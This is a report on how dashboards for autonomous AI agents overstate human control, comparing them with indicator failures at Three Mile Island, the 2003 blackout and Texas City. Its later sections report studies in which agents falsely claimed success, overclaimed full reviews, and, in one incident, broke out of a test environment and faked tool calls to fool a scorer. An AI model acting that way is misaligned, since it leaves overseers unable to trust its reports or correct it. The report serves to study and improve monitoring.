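# Dashboards that overstate human control over autonomous AI systems

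## What oversight dashboards claim and what oversight requires

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools that change files, accounts or other systems. For example, a chatbot can draft an email, while an agent can also look up the address, attach the file and send it. In most agents, a large language model, the kind of system that produces the text in ChatGPT, turns the goal into a plan, and a layer of software carries out the plan through browsers, file editors and links to other services. The plan may not fit the goal, and the software may depart from the plan when carrying it out. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, Passi and Singh call this the goal-plan-execution gap. They expect these failures to become less frequent as agents improve, but never to disappear.

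People supervise agents mostly through a screen. In this report, an operator is anyone who does this supervision, from a security team watching hundreds of agents to an office worker who has given an agent a folder of receipts. A dashboard is any interface through which a person watches or directs an autonomous system, including logs, prompts and stop buttons.

Operators depend more on the dashboard when they do less of the work themselves. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 prominent agents, all of which could make at least three tool calls unaided and write to a computer as well as read from it. The index's five-level autonomy scale runs from level 1, where the user directs the work and makes the decisions, to level 5, where the agent runs with full autonomy and the user observes. Chat assistants were mostly at levels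 1 to 3. The five browser agents were at levels 4 and 5, and two of them gave the user no easy way to step in before the task had finished. The operator of a level 5 agent knows little about the work beyond what the dashboard displays.

### An expense report, from instruction to result

Anthropic's help page *Get started with Claude Cowork* lists an expense report as a sample job for Claude Cowork, an agent for office work. The operator drops receipts into a folder and types a request. The agent analyses the request, makes a plan, splits a large job into subtasks, runs code in an isolated environment on Anthropic's servers, and delivers a file that the operator can preview and download.

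While the agent works, progress indicators show the current step alongside the model's account of its reasoning. This record of plans, steps and summaries is called the trace. The operator can type a correction partway through. If the agent is about to delete a file permanently, an approval prompt appears so that a person can allow or refuse the action before it runs. A stop control, which is a button or command, lets the operator pause, cancel or end the agent's activity. The operator can also leave, since the agent does not need anyone watching.

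Suppose the folder holds forty receipts, and the agent enters one of them, a 310-euro hotel receipt from Lisbon, as 310 dollars. Nothing crashes, the formulas work and the total looks plausible. The trace may contain a line with the amount and no currency sign. No approval prompt appears, because the agent isn't deleting anything. The stop button works, but the operator has no reason to press it. If the finance department pays the claim before anyone checks it again, the payment will still be wrong after the spreadsheet is fixed.

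### Claims of visibility and claims of control

Makers of agents claim that their dashboards give operators visibility, meaning they can see what the agent does, and control, meaning they can stop it. Marketing tends to mix the two claims, and *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (OpenAI, 2025) included both. OpenAI told users "you're always in control", and backed this with permission requests before consequential actions and the ability to interrupt at any point. Further down, it said an on-screen narration would let users see "exactly what ChatGPT is doing".

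That launch post now carries a notice that it is outdated, but OpenAI has since made a similar promise. *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) offers shared agents for teams and again assures people who delegate work that they stay in control. Users can require these agents to get approval before a sensitive step, such as sending an email. The analytics screen counts completed runs and the people using each agent. A manager can see from these counts how busy an agent is, but not whether its work was right. Administrators can view the record of individual runs in a separate interface.

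Anthropic makes a more specific claim about visibility on its *Claude Cowork* product page, where it says users see each step: "the files it opens, tools it uses, and choices it makes". It also says the agent waits for approval before significant actions if the user has enabled the permission settings. On the help page, Anthropic explains that a mode called Auto is becoming the default on most of its plans. Auto replaces many of the approval prompts with an automated check, which the company warns "can miss risky actions".

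A claim of control can also stop being true when the operator is away. Under the heading "You're in control", Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* explains how to stop the agent or take over its browser. Earlier on the page, Google advises against scheduling sensitive tasks because a user who is offline when a task runs may be unable to stop it.

When Microsoft (2025) announced Agent 365, a console for IT departments, it promised that they could track every agent in use across their organisation, "eliminating blind spots". But the same announcement lists "shadow agents", which staff bring in without approval, as coming to the inventory "soon", and these are the agents an IT department is least likely to know about already.

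A product may let users stop an agent without showing them in detail what it has done. Of the 30 products in the index, Staufer and colleagues found documented pause or stop mechanisms in 20 but detailed action traces in only 10. Six more showed summarised reasoning without a detailed record of tool use. So at least ten products had a documented way to stop the agent but no documented detailed trace to help users decide when to use it. Four others ran autonomously and had no documented stop option. The index is based on public documents as of the end of 2025, without product testing, so some products may have features that were not documented.

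### What supervision takes

Passi and Singh, who draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, consider a stop button a small part of what an operator needs. They divide effective oversight into four components.

Knowledge is what the operator understands about the agent's abilities, its limits and how it tends to fail. An operator who knows that agents can mishandle currencies will check the Lisbon receipt first. Observation means being able to see and interpret the work, including the intermediate steps and assumptions behind the final file. Control is the power to direct how the agent works, for example by limiting its tools and data, requiring confirmation for some actions or forbidding others. The last component, timely intervention, means pausing, redirecting, revising, rolling back or shutting down the agent before errors compound.

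Intervention depends on the other three. An operator needs to know what the agent has done to know when to pause it. In the systems that Passi and Singh observed, builders put most of their effort into intervention, some into control, and least into knowledge and observation. Passi and Singh based this judgement on the products they happened to study, but the gap between stop buttons and detailed traces in the index is consistent with it. They call a severe imbalance nominal oversight, in which a pause button, a prompt or a progress report gives the appearance of supervision without the conditions for acting on it.

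*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene when needed. It assesses the effectiveness of oversight by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, a system with a named supervisor and a full set of controls has effective oversight only if the supervisor finds faults and corrects them in time to prevent or reduce harm. Gaube and colleagues warn that a badly designed arrangement can produce an "illusion of human control", in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

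People often use "oversight" and "control" interchangeably, including in law. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) uses "control" for measures that act before or during operation to prevent failures, and "oversight" for detecting failures, remedying them or setting policy so that they don't recur. Either can exist without the other. A fuel injector pump works too fast for any human to oversee, so engineers build its limits in beforehand, which provides control without ongoing oversight. Reviewing an agent's logs afterward is oversight but not control. An alarm that calls a person to an anomaly falls between the two, and it prevents harm only if that person has some means of control.

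Passi and Singh treat control as one component of oversight, while Manheim and Homewood treat the two as parallel categories of supervision. The disagreement is mostly about classification. Under either scheme, seeing a fault and being able to change the outcome are separate capacities, and a dashboard can provide one without the other.

### From a fault to its correction

A fault in an agent's work leads to a human correction only if four things happen in order. The dashboard has to show the fault. The operator has to notice it, and then judge correctly what it is and what to do about it. Finally, the control that the operator reaches for has to work in time. The chance of a correction is the product of four probabilities, each one conditional on the success of everything before it:

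P(corrected) = P(shown) × P(noticed, if shown) × P(judged correctly, if noticed) × P(control works in time, if judged correctly)

Passi and Singh's components fit this chain fairly well. Observation covers showing and noticing, knowledge supports judging, and control and timely intervention make up the final link.

Nuclear safety analysts have long worked with something similar. In Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, in *The NRC's New Human Reliability Analysis Method IDHEAS-ECA*, staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission describe how to estimate the chance that people fail at an action a plant needs from them. The method divides the action into detection, understanding, decision-making and execution, plus coordination where several teams take part. Time gets separate treatment. If Pc is the chance of failing through human error when there is enough time, and Pt is the chance that the action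 takes longer than the situation allows, the overall chance of failure is

P = 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt)

With made-up values of 0.10 for error and 0.20 for running out of time, P = 1 − 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.28. Success is again a product, because the crew must both get the action right and have enough time. Display design is one of the 20 factors in the calculation that influence performance. The conditions that Xing and colleagues list as making error more likely include indicators that don't stand out from a crowded background and related information scattered across the interface.

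The nuclear method also shows how much depends on the setting. *IDHEAS Suite for Human Reliability Analysis*, by Chang, Xing and DeJesus Segarra, gives a straightforward procedure with many steps a starting error probability of one in a thousand. That figure draws on a database built from more than 300 sources, and it assumes a team whose members can catch each other's slips, which one person glancing at an agent's trace between meetings does not have.

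The figures in this example are invented. A dashboard shows 90% of an agent's faults. The operator, who has other work to do, notices 30% of the faults shown and judges 80% of those correctly. The control works in time for 90% of the faults judged correctly.

0.90 × 0.30 × 0.80 × 0.90 ≈ 0.19

Of every 100 faults, the screen shows 90, the operator notices 27 and correctly diagnoses about 22, and 19 are corrected. The maker could truthfully advertise a screen that shows 90% of faults, even though about four in five go uncorrected.

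Improving the display further would barely help. If the screen showed every fault and nothing else changed, the product would rise only to about 0.22. Doubling the share that the operator notices, from 30% to 60%, would bring it to 0.39. The links also affect one another. Suppose the maker reaches 100% by printing a much longer log, and the operator then notices only 20% of the faults in it. The product falls to 0.14, so the more complete display leads to fewer corrections. This is plausible, since Passi and Singh point out that a scrolling log of tool use is easy for builders to provide but does little to help a user recognise when an agent keeps a wrong result.

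The arithmetic is crude. It counts a wrong currency and a wiped database as one fault each, and it ignores the harm done by false alarms, when an operator halts an agent that was working properly. Under the most demanding standard in Gaube and colleagues, oversight must also limit the risks that human intervention introduces. The product does, however, keep a strong figure for one link from being mistaken for a figure for the whole chain.

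This report calls that mistake overstatement, the gap between the visibility or control that a dashboard implies and what it delivers. Coverage is the share of a system's relevant actions or faults that a monitor or control reaches. The display in the example has 90% coverage. An operator who takes "90% of faults shown" to mean "90% of faults under control" is off by about 71 percentage points, even though the 90% figure is accurate.

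Dashboards can overstate human control without anyone lying. Passi and Singh trace much of the problem to ordinary product work: designers start from the information that a system makes easily available, a confirmation prompt takes less effort than a usable account of what an agent has done, and the market rewards agents that finish a job without friction. Headlines can add to the false impression. Microsoft's current product page for Agent 365, for example, is titled *Stay in control as agents become part of everyday work*. According to its FAQ, agents from Microsoft's own channels appear in the inventory automatically once they have a registered identity, but agents built elsewhere "will require additional steps". Microsoft discloses this limit openly, but a manager who reads only the title or only the inventory screen can still believe that the list is complete.

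This belief also affects who gets blamed. Passi and Singh borrow the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs responsibility for a failure that others shaped. The operator in the expense example had a trace and a stop button, so it looks as though they could have caught the error.

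## Indicators that report the wrong thing or fail silently

The display in the expense example left out a currency, but nothing on it was false or out of date. Two other faults are worse because they give the operator a false picture. In the first, an indicator shows that a command was sent, and the operator reads it as the state of the equipment. For instance, a light changes when the controls order a valve to close, whether or not the valve moves. The standard example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In the second, the monitor stops working and the operator takes its silence to mean that all is well. The North American blackout of August 2003 is the standard example of this fault.

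### The relief valve at Three Mile Island

In Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, water under high pressure carried heat away from the reactor core. A tank called the pressurizer kept that pressure within limits. A relief valve at the top of the tank opened when the pressure rose too high and closed when it fell. If the relief valve failed to close, operators could stop the leak by shutting a block valve on the same line.

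Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island shut down. Emergency pumps started, but a maintenance error had left their valves closed, so the reactor heated up faster than it should have. The relief valve opened as designed and the reactor shut itself down. When the pressure then dropped, the relief valve stuck open, and cooling water escaped through an opening of about two square inches. This account follows *Root causes of the Three Mile Island accident* by Rosztoczy (2019), an engineer who ran safety analysis at another reactor maker and later worked for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

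The control room at Three Mile Island had no direct reading of the valve's position. An indicator light was added after the valve stuck open a year before the accident. According to the Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, the official inquiry that President Carter ordered, the light showed only that the controls had sent a signal to close the valve. It would have shown the same thing if the signal had not reached the valve, the valve had not moved, or the flow had not stopped. Whenever the valve worked, the light matched its position, so normal operation gave operators no reason to distinguish between the signal and the valve's actual position.

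The operators concluded that the valve had closed, so they were puzzled that the pressure in the cooling system was falling while the water level in the pressurizer was rising. They had been trained to treat the pressurizer level as a measure of the water in the whole system. The high level led them to think there was too much water, and they worried about the system "going solid", or filling up completely. So they cut the emergency injection of cooling water from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Steam was actually forming in the core, and the system was losing water. The level gauge worked properly, but it measured only the water in the pressurizer, and the operators read it as the water over the fuel.

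Other instruments also showed signs of a leak. Rosztoczy lists a high temperature in the relief valve's drain pipe, a high-water alarm from the containment building's sump, rising temperature and pressure in that building, high neutron readings and vibrating coolant pumps. Any of these could have led the crew to the open valve. But the Kemeny Commission found that more than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the crew had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. The printer that logged alarms fell more than an hour behind and at one point jammed.

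Two hours and 20 minutes into the accident, the crew learned that the relief valve was open, and they closed the block valve. That stopped the leak, but too little cooling water went into the reactor for long stretches of the day. Much of the core was uncovered and severely damaged. The commission estimated that the cladding had failed on around 90% of the fuel rods.

### How much the light was to blame

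Other investigations blamed the accident on operator error, because it would have stayed minor if the crew had left the emergency cooling on. The Kemeny Commission agreed that this was true but thought it missed the fundamental causes. The commission blamed people more than equipment, and the American Institute of Physics, in a magazine report, quoted its conclusion that the major cause was "people-related problems". Those people included the ones who had trained the crew, written the procedures and handled earlier warnings. The emergency procedure for a stuck relief valve didn't mention that coolant would keep escaping until someone closed the block valve. In September 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. The crew there also interfered with the emergency injection, apparently because the pressurizer level was rising.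 They closed the block valve after about 20 minutes, with the reactor at only 9% power, and no serious harm followed. Neither Babcock & Wilcox nor the NRC told other plants what the crew should have done.

Rosztoczy blames earlier failures in the plant's design and safety analysis, which he thinks the inquiries neglected. Relief valves at Babcock & Wilcox plants had failed to close seven times before the accident. The designers hadn't classed the valve as safety equipment, which would have required tests under accident conditions. They also hadn't analysed leaks smaller than about 0.1 square feet, roughly seven times the area of the valve's opening, because they assumed smaller leaks were milder. But a leak from the top of the pressurizer behaves quite differently. The designers didn't know this, so neither the training nor the plant simulator covered it.

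These explanations fit different parts of the accident. The light best explains why the leak lasted so long, because the crew shut the block valve once they knew the relief valve was open. It explains less well why they cut the injection, which the Davis-Besse crew had also done. The Kemeny Commission concluded that full injection would have prevented core damage even with the valve stuck open. An indicator of the valve's true position would probably have shortened the accident, and better training on the level gauge might have prevented the core damage even without such an indicator.

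### The alarms that stopped in Ohio

A power company's control room has too many readings for anyone to follow at once, so operators at FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio, relied on sounds, on-screen warnings and printed logs to tell them when a line or generator needed attention. The software that produced these alarms failed shortly after 14:14 on 14 August 2003, according to *August 14th Blackout*, the final report of the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force.

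FirstEnergy's later analysis suggests that the program stalled while processing an alarm, and new data piled up behind it until the buffers overflowed. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) noted that the fault lay somewhere in about four million lines of code. The rest of the control system generally kept collecting accurate readings and sending them to neighbouring companies. FirstEnergy's own operators could have found the same readings by paging through many separate displays, but they had no reason to try because they didn't know that the alarms had failed. FirstEnergy's alarm system had no alarm for its own failure, though such systems can include one.

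At 14:41 the server that ran the alarm program failed too, and a backup took over. The stalled program transferred to the backup, which failed 13 minutes later. Each failure automatically paged the company's computer staff, who began work without telling the control room. They restarted the main server at 15:08. Diagnostics confirmed that the expected processes were running, and the staff believed they had fixed the problem. But the alarms were still frozen, and nobody had checked with the operators whether an alarm could reach them.

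The loss of the servers also stopped many of the paper charts on the control room wall from updating. The paper kept scrolling while the pens drew a straight line at the last valid measurement, and the task force found no sign that anyone noticed.

| Time | Power lines and computers | FirstEnergy's control room |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The last valid alarm arrives. | Nobody notices that the alarms have stopped. |
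| 14:27 | The Star–South Canton line trips and reconnects. | A neighbouring utility calls about it at 14:32. The operators have no record of a trip. |
| 14:54 | The backup alarm server fails. | Computer staff get a page but don't tell the operators. |
| 15:05 | The Harding–Chamberlin line trips. | No alarm sounds. |
| 15:19 | Alarms remain frozen after the restart. | The neighbour calls again. An operator replies that no alarm has come in. |
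| 15:32 | The Hanna–Juniper line trips. | No alarm sounds. |
| 15:41 | The Star–South Canton line goes out for good. | At 15:42 an operator tells the computer staff that nothing is updating. |
| 16:05 | The Sammis–Star line trips, and the wider collapse begins. | The company has not declared an emergency. |

The three lines that went out between 15:05 and 15:41 had all touched overgrown trees while carrying no more than their emergency ratings. As each failed, its load moved to the others. The collapse cut power to fifty million people in eight states and parts of Canada, according to CBS News' *Anatomy Of A Blackout*.

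### A second monitor, switched off

FirstEnergy's regional coordinator, the Midwest ISO (MISO), was supposed to spot trouble across company boundaries. MISO used a state estimator, a program that combines measurements with a model of the network to work out voltages and flows. Another program then tested whether the network could survive the loss of one more line.

At about 12:15 the state estimator's result had too large an error because its model listed an out-of-service line as working. An analyst turned off the trigger that ran the program every five minutes, corrected the model, and got a good solution at 13:00. The analyst then forgot to turn the trigger back on and went to lunch.

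MISO discovered this at about 14:40. By then another line, Stuart–Atlanta, had tripped and the model had not been updated, so the program failed again. An engineer suspected that line, but a MISO operator mistakenly insisted it was in service. A phone call to PJM, the neighbouring coordinator, confirmed that the line was out, and the program produced a valid result at 15:41. Full automatic operation resumed at 16:04, about two minutes before the wider collapse.

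MISO's tool for monitoring key groups of lines kept running, but its results were obsolete after 15:05 because its model still included the Harding–Chamberlin line. It therefore predicted no overload if Hanna–Juniper also failed. This failure is closer to the relief valve light than to the dead alarms, because the tool kept producing new output based on an assumption about the equipment. At the time, MISO considered its state estimator and the associated testing program to be still under development, which makes their failure less surprising.

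### When silence counts as evidence

FirstEnergy's operators had other sources of information, mainly the telephone. American Electric Power (AEP), the neighbouring utility, called at 14:32 to report that the Star–South Canton line had tripped, and again at 15:19 with confirmation from its own equipment. FirstEnergy's operator answered that there had been no trouble or alarms, so there was no problem. Misled by the lack of alarms at FirstEnergy, where the alarm system had failed, AEP decided a minute later to treat its own correct data as a "fluke".

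The operator of the Perry nuclear plant called at about 15:35 to report spikes, at 15:42 to report voltage swings, and at 15:46 to say that the unit was close to tripping. MISO and PJM also called about overloads. FirstEnergy's staff came to accept that something was wrong but thought the problem was outside their own system. At 15:56 one of them still thought AEP must have lost some major equipment.

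A little arithmetic shows why it was a mistake to set the silence against the calls. Suppose a monitor catches every serious fault when it works, never raises a false alarm, and is dead with probability d. Let f be the chance of a serious fault during a shift. If the monitor's condition has nothing to do with the fault, the chance that there is a fault despite the silence is

P(fault | silence) = f × d / (1 − f + f × d)

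Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a fault is f = 0.05 and the chance that the monitor is dead is d = 0.01. When the monitor is silent, the chance of a fault is about 0.0005, or one in 1,900, and an operator can reasonably relax. But if the monitor is certainly dead, d equals 1 and the chance of a fault is one in 20, the same as with no monitor. Outside calls that contradict a silent monitor are evidence of both a fault and a dead monitor. FirstEnergy's operators treated d as near zero and discounted the calls.

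The formula overstates how reassuring a silent monitor is, because it treats monitor failures as independent of the events being monitored. Monitors can be most likely to fail when there is most to report. FirstEnergy's program stalled while handling an alarm, and the printer at Three Mile Island fell behind when alarms came in fastest.

The software failure was not the only cause of the blackout. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by NERC, the electricity industry's reliability council, attributed the blackout to decisions by people and organisations and rejected explanations such as "the alarm processor failed". The task force likewise criticised FirstEnergy's tree trimming, its training and the poor sharing of information between operators. It calculated that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis–Star line tripped could have averted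 the blackout. Working alarms would have given the operators more time to consider this, but FirstEnergy could cut off little demand quickly by remote control, and its operators had no simulator training for emergencies.

### Where an agent's "done" comes from

Suppose the operator in the expense example asks the agent to submit the finished report through the company's finance portal. The agent has to call the portal, the portal has to accept the data, and a claim has to appear in the portal's records. The agent then writes "submitted" in its final message. If the dashboard turns that message into a green "done" badge, the operator sees only the agent's own account of its work. The dashboard could instead query the portal for a claim number, which would show the operator the state of the affected system.

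A status badge based on an agent's final message can be worse evidence than the light at Three Mile Island, which at least depended on a real signal. A language model generates the message, and nothing guarantees that it matches the commands the agent issued. The agent can report a submission that the portal rejected or one that it never attempted.

*MCAIR* (2026), a paper on detecting such reports, gives a formal definition. Let φ_exec be 1 if the record of the agent's actions supports the conclusion that it completed the task, and 0 otherwise. Let φ_report be 1 if the final report claims or strongly implies completion. The report is faithful when φ_exec = φ_report, so an honest admission of failure counts as faithful. It overstates the work when

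φ_exec < φ_report

which can happen only when the first is 0 and the second is 1. The definition relies on the record of actions, and that record may itself be incomplete. A stricter test looks at the system that the agent was supposed to change.

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service jobs carried out by agents from eight model families. After each job, a program compared the database with the required result. The agents failed 1,730 jobs, and in 616 of those (36% of failures and about 6% of all jobs) the closing message claimed success, for instance by confirming a refund that didn't exist. Advani sorted the messages by matching phrases, and a human check of 200 cases agreed with 91.5% of the labels.

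False success made up between 45% and 48% of failures in the airline and retail jobs, where only the agent could change the system, but only 3% in telecom jobs, where the simulated customer could independently check the state of the device. An independent check may discourage false claims of success, but Advani treats this as a hypothesis because only one such setting was available and it produced just 15 false successes.

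In a second set of tasks, involving apps for shopping, payments and music, the agents themselves wrote "success" or "fail" into a database. They wrote "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs with an explicit status. Advani excluded two of the four agent designs from this count because they wrote "success" on completion whatever the outcome. A dashboard that displayed their status field could not show a failure. The models in this part of the study, such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, are now old, so the design fault matters more than the percentage.

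### Reviews that agents did not finish

Newer agents also overstate what they have done. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on long but feasible review jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service or a check of a collection of mathematical proofs. The instructions asked each agent to explain how it had scoped its review. The researchers then compared the final report with the record of what the agent had read, leniently counting a file as covered if the agent had seen one line unique to it.

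Agents left at least one file unopened or unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). In 409 of these incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a full review, and in 213 more it didn't mention the gap. These misleading reports made up 80.4% of the incomplete runs, ranging from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. In the remaining 152 runs, the agent admitted the gap.

Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had covered every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 76.8%, but anyone reading their reports would know that the job wasn't finished.

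In a separate experiment with six models, agents that had to delegate parts of the review to subagents covered more files. But when their reviews were incomplete, 83–100% of the reports, depending on the model, still didn't disclose the gap.

These rates come from five scenarios that Smyth and colleagues deliberately made demanding, with a language model judging what the reports claimed. They don't describe agent work in general. A model may have become much more honest about one kind of work and still overstate its coverage of a long file review. Digital Applied (2026), a company's summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, gives a rate of 4.6% for dishonest summaries of code, down from 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. But 40 of Fable 5's 53 incomplete runs in Smyth and colleagues' test ended in a misleading report.

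Smyth and colleagues suspect that training is partly responsible. If the scoring system used in training can't distinguish finished work from a convincing claim of it, it will reward both. OpenAI has tried to counter this by giving its o3 model impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out later, but 48.4% of their incomplete runs still included a claim of a full review. The experiment didn't test whether training caused the false claims.

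### When an agent's record goes quiet

An activity log with no new entries could mean that an agent has finished, is waiting for a reply or has crashed. It could also mean that the agent is still working but the logging has failed. In 3,120 runs from Advani's second set of tasks, the agent stopped partway and wrote no status. A dashboard that kept displaying "running" after the agent stopped would have been wrong in all of these runs.

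Neither Advani nor Smyth and colleagues document a failure like FirstEnergy's in which an agent kept running after its logging stopped and its operator took the lack of new entries to mean that nothing was wrong. This doesn't show that such failures are rare, because a log that stops has no entries for what it missed, and someone has to compare it with another record to find the gap.

The closest case that Smyth and colleagues cite involves falsified records. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated an incident in which OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment. The agents expected an automated scorer to inspect their records, and some tried to tamper with those records. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. A log that an agent can write to is therefore weaker evidence than one kept by the system that receives the agent's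 tool calls.

### Independent readings, time stamps and heartbeats

To keep operators from mistaking a command for the equipment's actual state, designers can measure the state separately. A relief valve needs a sensor that responds to the valve's position, backed by signs of flow such as the temperature in the discharge pipe. NRC's *Bulletin 79-06A* (1979), issued seventeen days after Three Mile Island and before the longer-term regulations, told plants with Westinghouse reactors to identify such signs for their own relief valves. Operators were not to base a decision on a single indication when others could confirm it.

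One way to check an AI agent's work is to read the result back from the affected system. For example, after an expense agent submits a report, separate software can query the finance portal for the claim and compare the amount and attachments with the request. The software should use its own connection and check the portal's records, because searching the agent's message for a claim number adds no new evidence.

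Asking another language model to read the record has the same weakness. Advani tested five models as judges and measured how often each ranked a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and no judge scored above 0.65 on the customer-service jobs, even when given the full task requirements. Confident closing language swayed them. A simple classifier trained on word patterns scored 0.83, and by flagging 10% of jobs it caught 72% of the false successes. Half of its flags were false alarms, so it could help a person decide which jobs to check but could not confirm that a job was done. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

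Time stamps help operators spot readings that were once true but may be out of date. They have to record when the system took the measurement, not when the screen last refreshed, because a display can keep updating after its data has stopped, as FirstEnergy's charts did. On an agent's dashboard, "submitted at 14:02, found in the portal at 14:05" shows an operator when both events happened and how old the confirmation is.

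A heartbeat is a signal a monitor sends at regular intervals to show that it is working. If it sends one every T minutes and a separate program raises a warning after k missed signals, operators learn of a failure within about k × T minutes. MISO's state estimator was due to run every five minutes and last succeeded at 13:00. A warning after two missed runs would have appeared at 13:10, an hour and a half before anyone noticed the problem.

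The heartbeat must pass through every part that can fail. A signal showing only that FirstEnergy's server was switched on would have looked normal after the 15:08 restart, even though the alarms were frozen. It is better to send a harmless dummy alarm through the whole system and check that it appears on the operator's screen. With one dummy alarm a minute and a warning after three misses, operators would have known about the failure before 14:20, about 45 minutes before Harding–Chamberlin tripped. The warning also has to go to the person who relies on the monitor; FirstEnergy's automatic pages worked, but they went to the computer staff.

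A supervising program could test an agent's log by periodically making a harmless tool call and checking that the entry arrives. Numbering the entries also helps, because a jump from entry 41 to entry 45 reveals a gap that would not show in an unnumbered list.

These signals are useful only if the dashboard can show uncertainty. A screen with only "open" and "closed", or "running" and "done", will show one of them even when nobody knows which is true. A third state, "unknown", should appear whenever an independent reading is missing or too old. The finance portal entry would then start as "submission requested, not confirmed" and change to "submitted" only when the claim appeared. If the portal was unreachable, the entry would stay the same.

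Setting the age limit for readings takes some judgement. If it is too short, the dashboard will fill with unknowns that clear up by themselves, and operators may learn to ignore them. If it is too long, the dashboard will show old readings as current. A limit of a few seconds might suit a valve in a reactor, while an hour is probably fine for an expense claim.

Even a fresh, independent reading confirms only what the software compares. A check that the portal's total matches the agent's spreadsheet would pass the Lisbon hotel bill at 310 dollars. To catch that error, the check has to compare the amount with the receipt.

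## Displays that show only part of the activity

A screen can mislead an operator by what it leaves out, even when every value on it is accurate and up to date. It may omit a limit, as when a trader sees the size of a position but not the maximum the firm allows. It may omit a relation between two values, such as the difference between the flow into a tank and the flow out of it. Or it may omit a whole system, as when a dashboard of AI agents lists only those the IT department knows about.

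### The tower at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 workers and injured 180 others. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) called it the country's worst industrial accident since 1990. Operators were restarting a distillation tower, a 170-foot column that separated a petroleum liquid into lighter and heavier parts. They pumped liquid into the tower for more than three hours without letting any out, according to the CSB's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007).

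The control room's level reading came from a transmitter that covered a five-foot span, about 3% of the tower's height, within the bottom nine feet. The screen gave the level as a percentage of that span, so 100% meant about nine feet of liquid, not a full tower. The night shift had filled the tower to a reading of 99%. The CSB later calculated that the liquid then stood at 13 feet, above the transmitter's range.

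| Time | Level on the screen | Actual level |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 | 93% (8.65 feet) | 67 feet |
| 11:50 | 88% (8.4 feet) | 98 feet |
| 12:42 | 80% (8 feet) | 140 feet |
| 13:04 | 78% (7.9 feet) | 158 feet |

The level reading fell as the tower filled because the transmitter was miscalibrated, and a separate high-level alarm never sounded. Texas City was therefore partly a case of faulty indicators, like Three Mile Island. But even a perfect transmitter would have read 100% whether the liquid stood at 10 feet or 158. Operators were used to working without knowing the true level. Liquid had risen past the transmitter's range in 15 of the 19 startups since April 2000, including this one, because crews worried more about running the tower too low and damaging the furnace.

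The flow readings could have revealed the problem. Subtracting the outflow from the inflow, which engineers call a material balance, gives the change in the amount of liquid. At Texas City the two readings were on different screens, and the control system didn't calculate the difference. At 10:10 the inflow was 20,000 barrels a day and the outflow reading was 4,100. The outflow reading was also wrong, since the CSB thinks nothing was leaving, but even with that error the difference was 15,900 barrels a day, or about 28,000 gallons an hour. That would fill the transmitter's whole span in about ten minutes, and the entire tower held only about 155,000 gallons.

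It's hard to know how much a combined display would have helped. The operator knew that the outlet valve was shut, because he had closed it himself after a confused instruction about which storage tanks were full. He expected the level to fall as the tower heated up, and the screen showed it falling. The startup procedure didn't require him to calculate a balance or include instructions for doing so. He was also running two other process units, and he had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row. Even so, a line reading "gaining 28,000 gallons an hour" would at least have contradicted the level shown on the screen. The CSB concluded that the separate screens made the imbalance less obvious, but it also blamed cost-cutting, thin staffing, poor training and outdated equipment.

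The operator became concerned about the lack of outflow and began to open the valve at 12:42. By 13:02 as much liquid was leaving as entering. But the liquid in the tower expanded as it heated, so its level kept rising even after the total amount began to fall. It spilled over the top at 13:14, and the vapour ignited six minutes later.

The CSB compared the Texas City screens with those at a Texaco plant in Milford Haven, Wales, which exploded in 1994. Operators there also saw the process in separate sections, without an overview or a material balance. After that accident, Britain's Health and Safety Executive recommended that control systems provide an overview and, where appropriate, balance summaries.

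### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 from trades that its senior staff could see accumulating on a screen. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described what happened in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that settled its case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. According to the SEC, the trouble began with SMARS, the software that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges.

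Knight installed new code on the eight SMARS servers in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of them and nobody checked the work. The eighth server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched Power Peg on. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted filled shares and triggered Power Peg to stop, so the function no longer stopped automatically. Knight hadn't tested it since.

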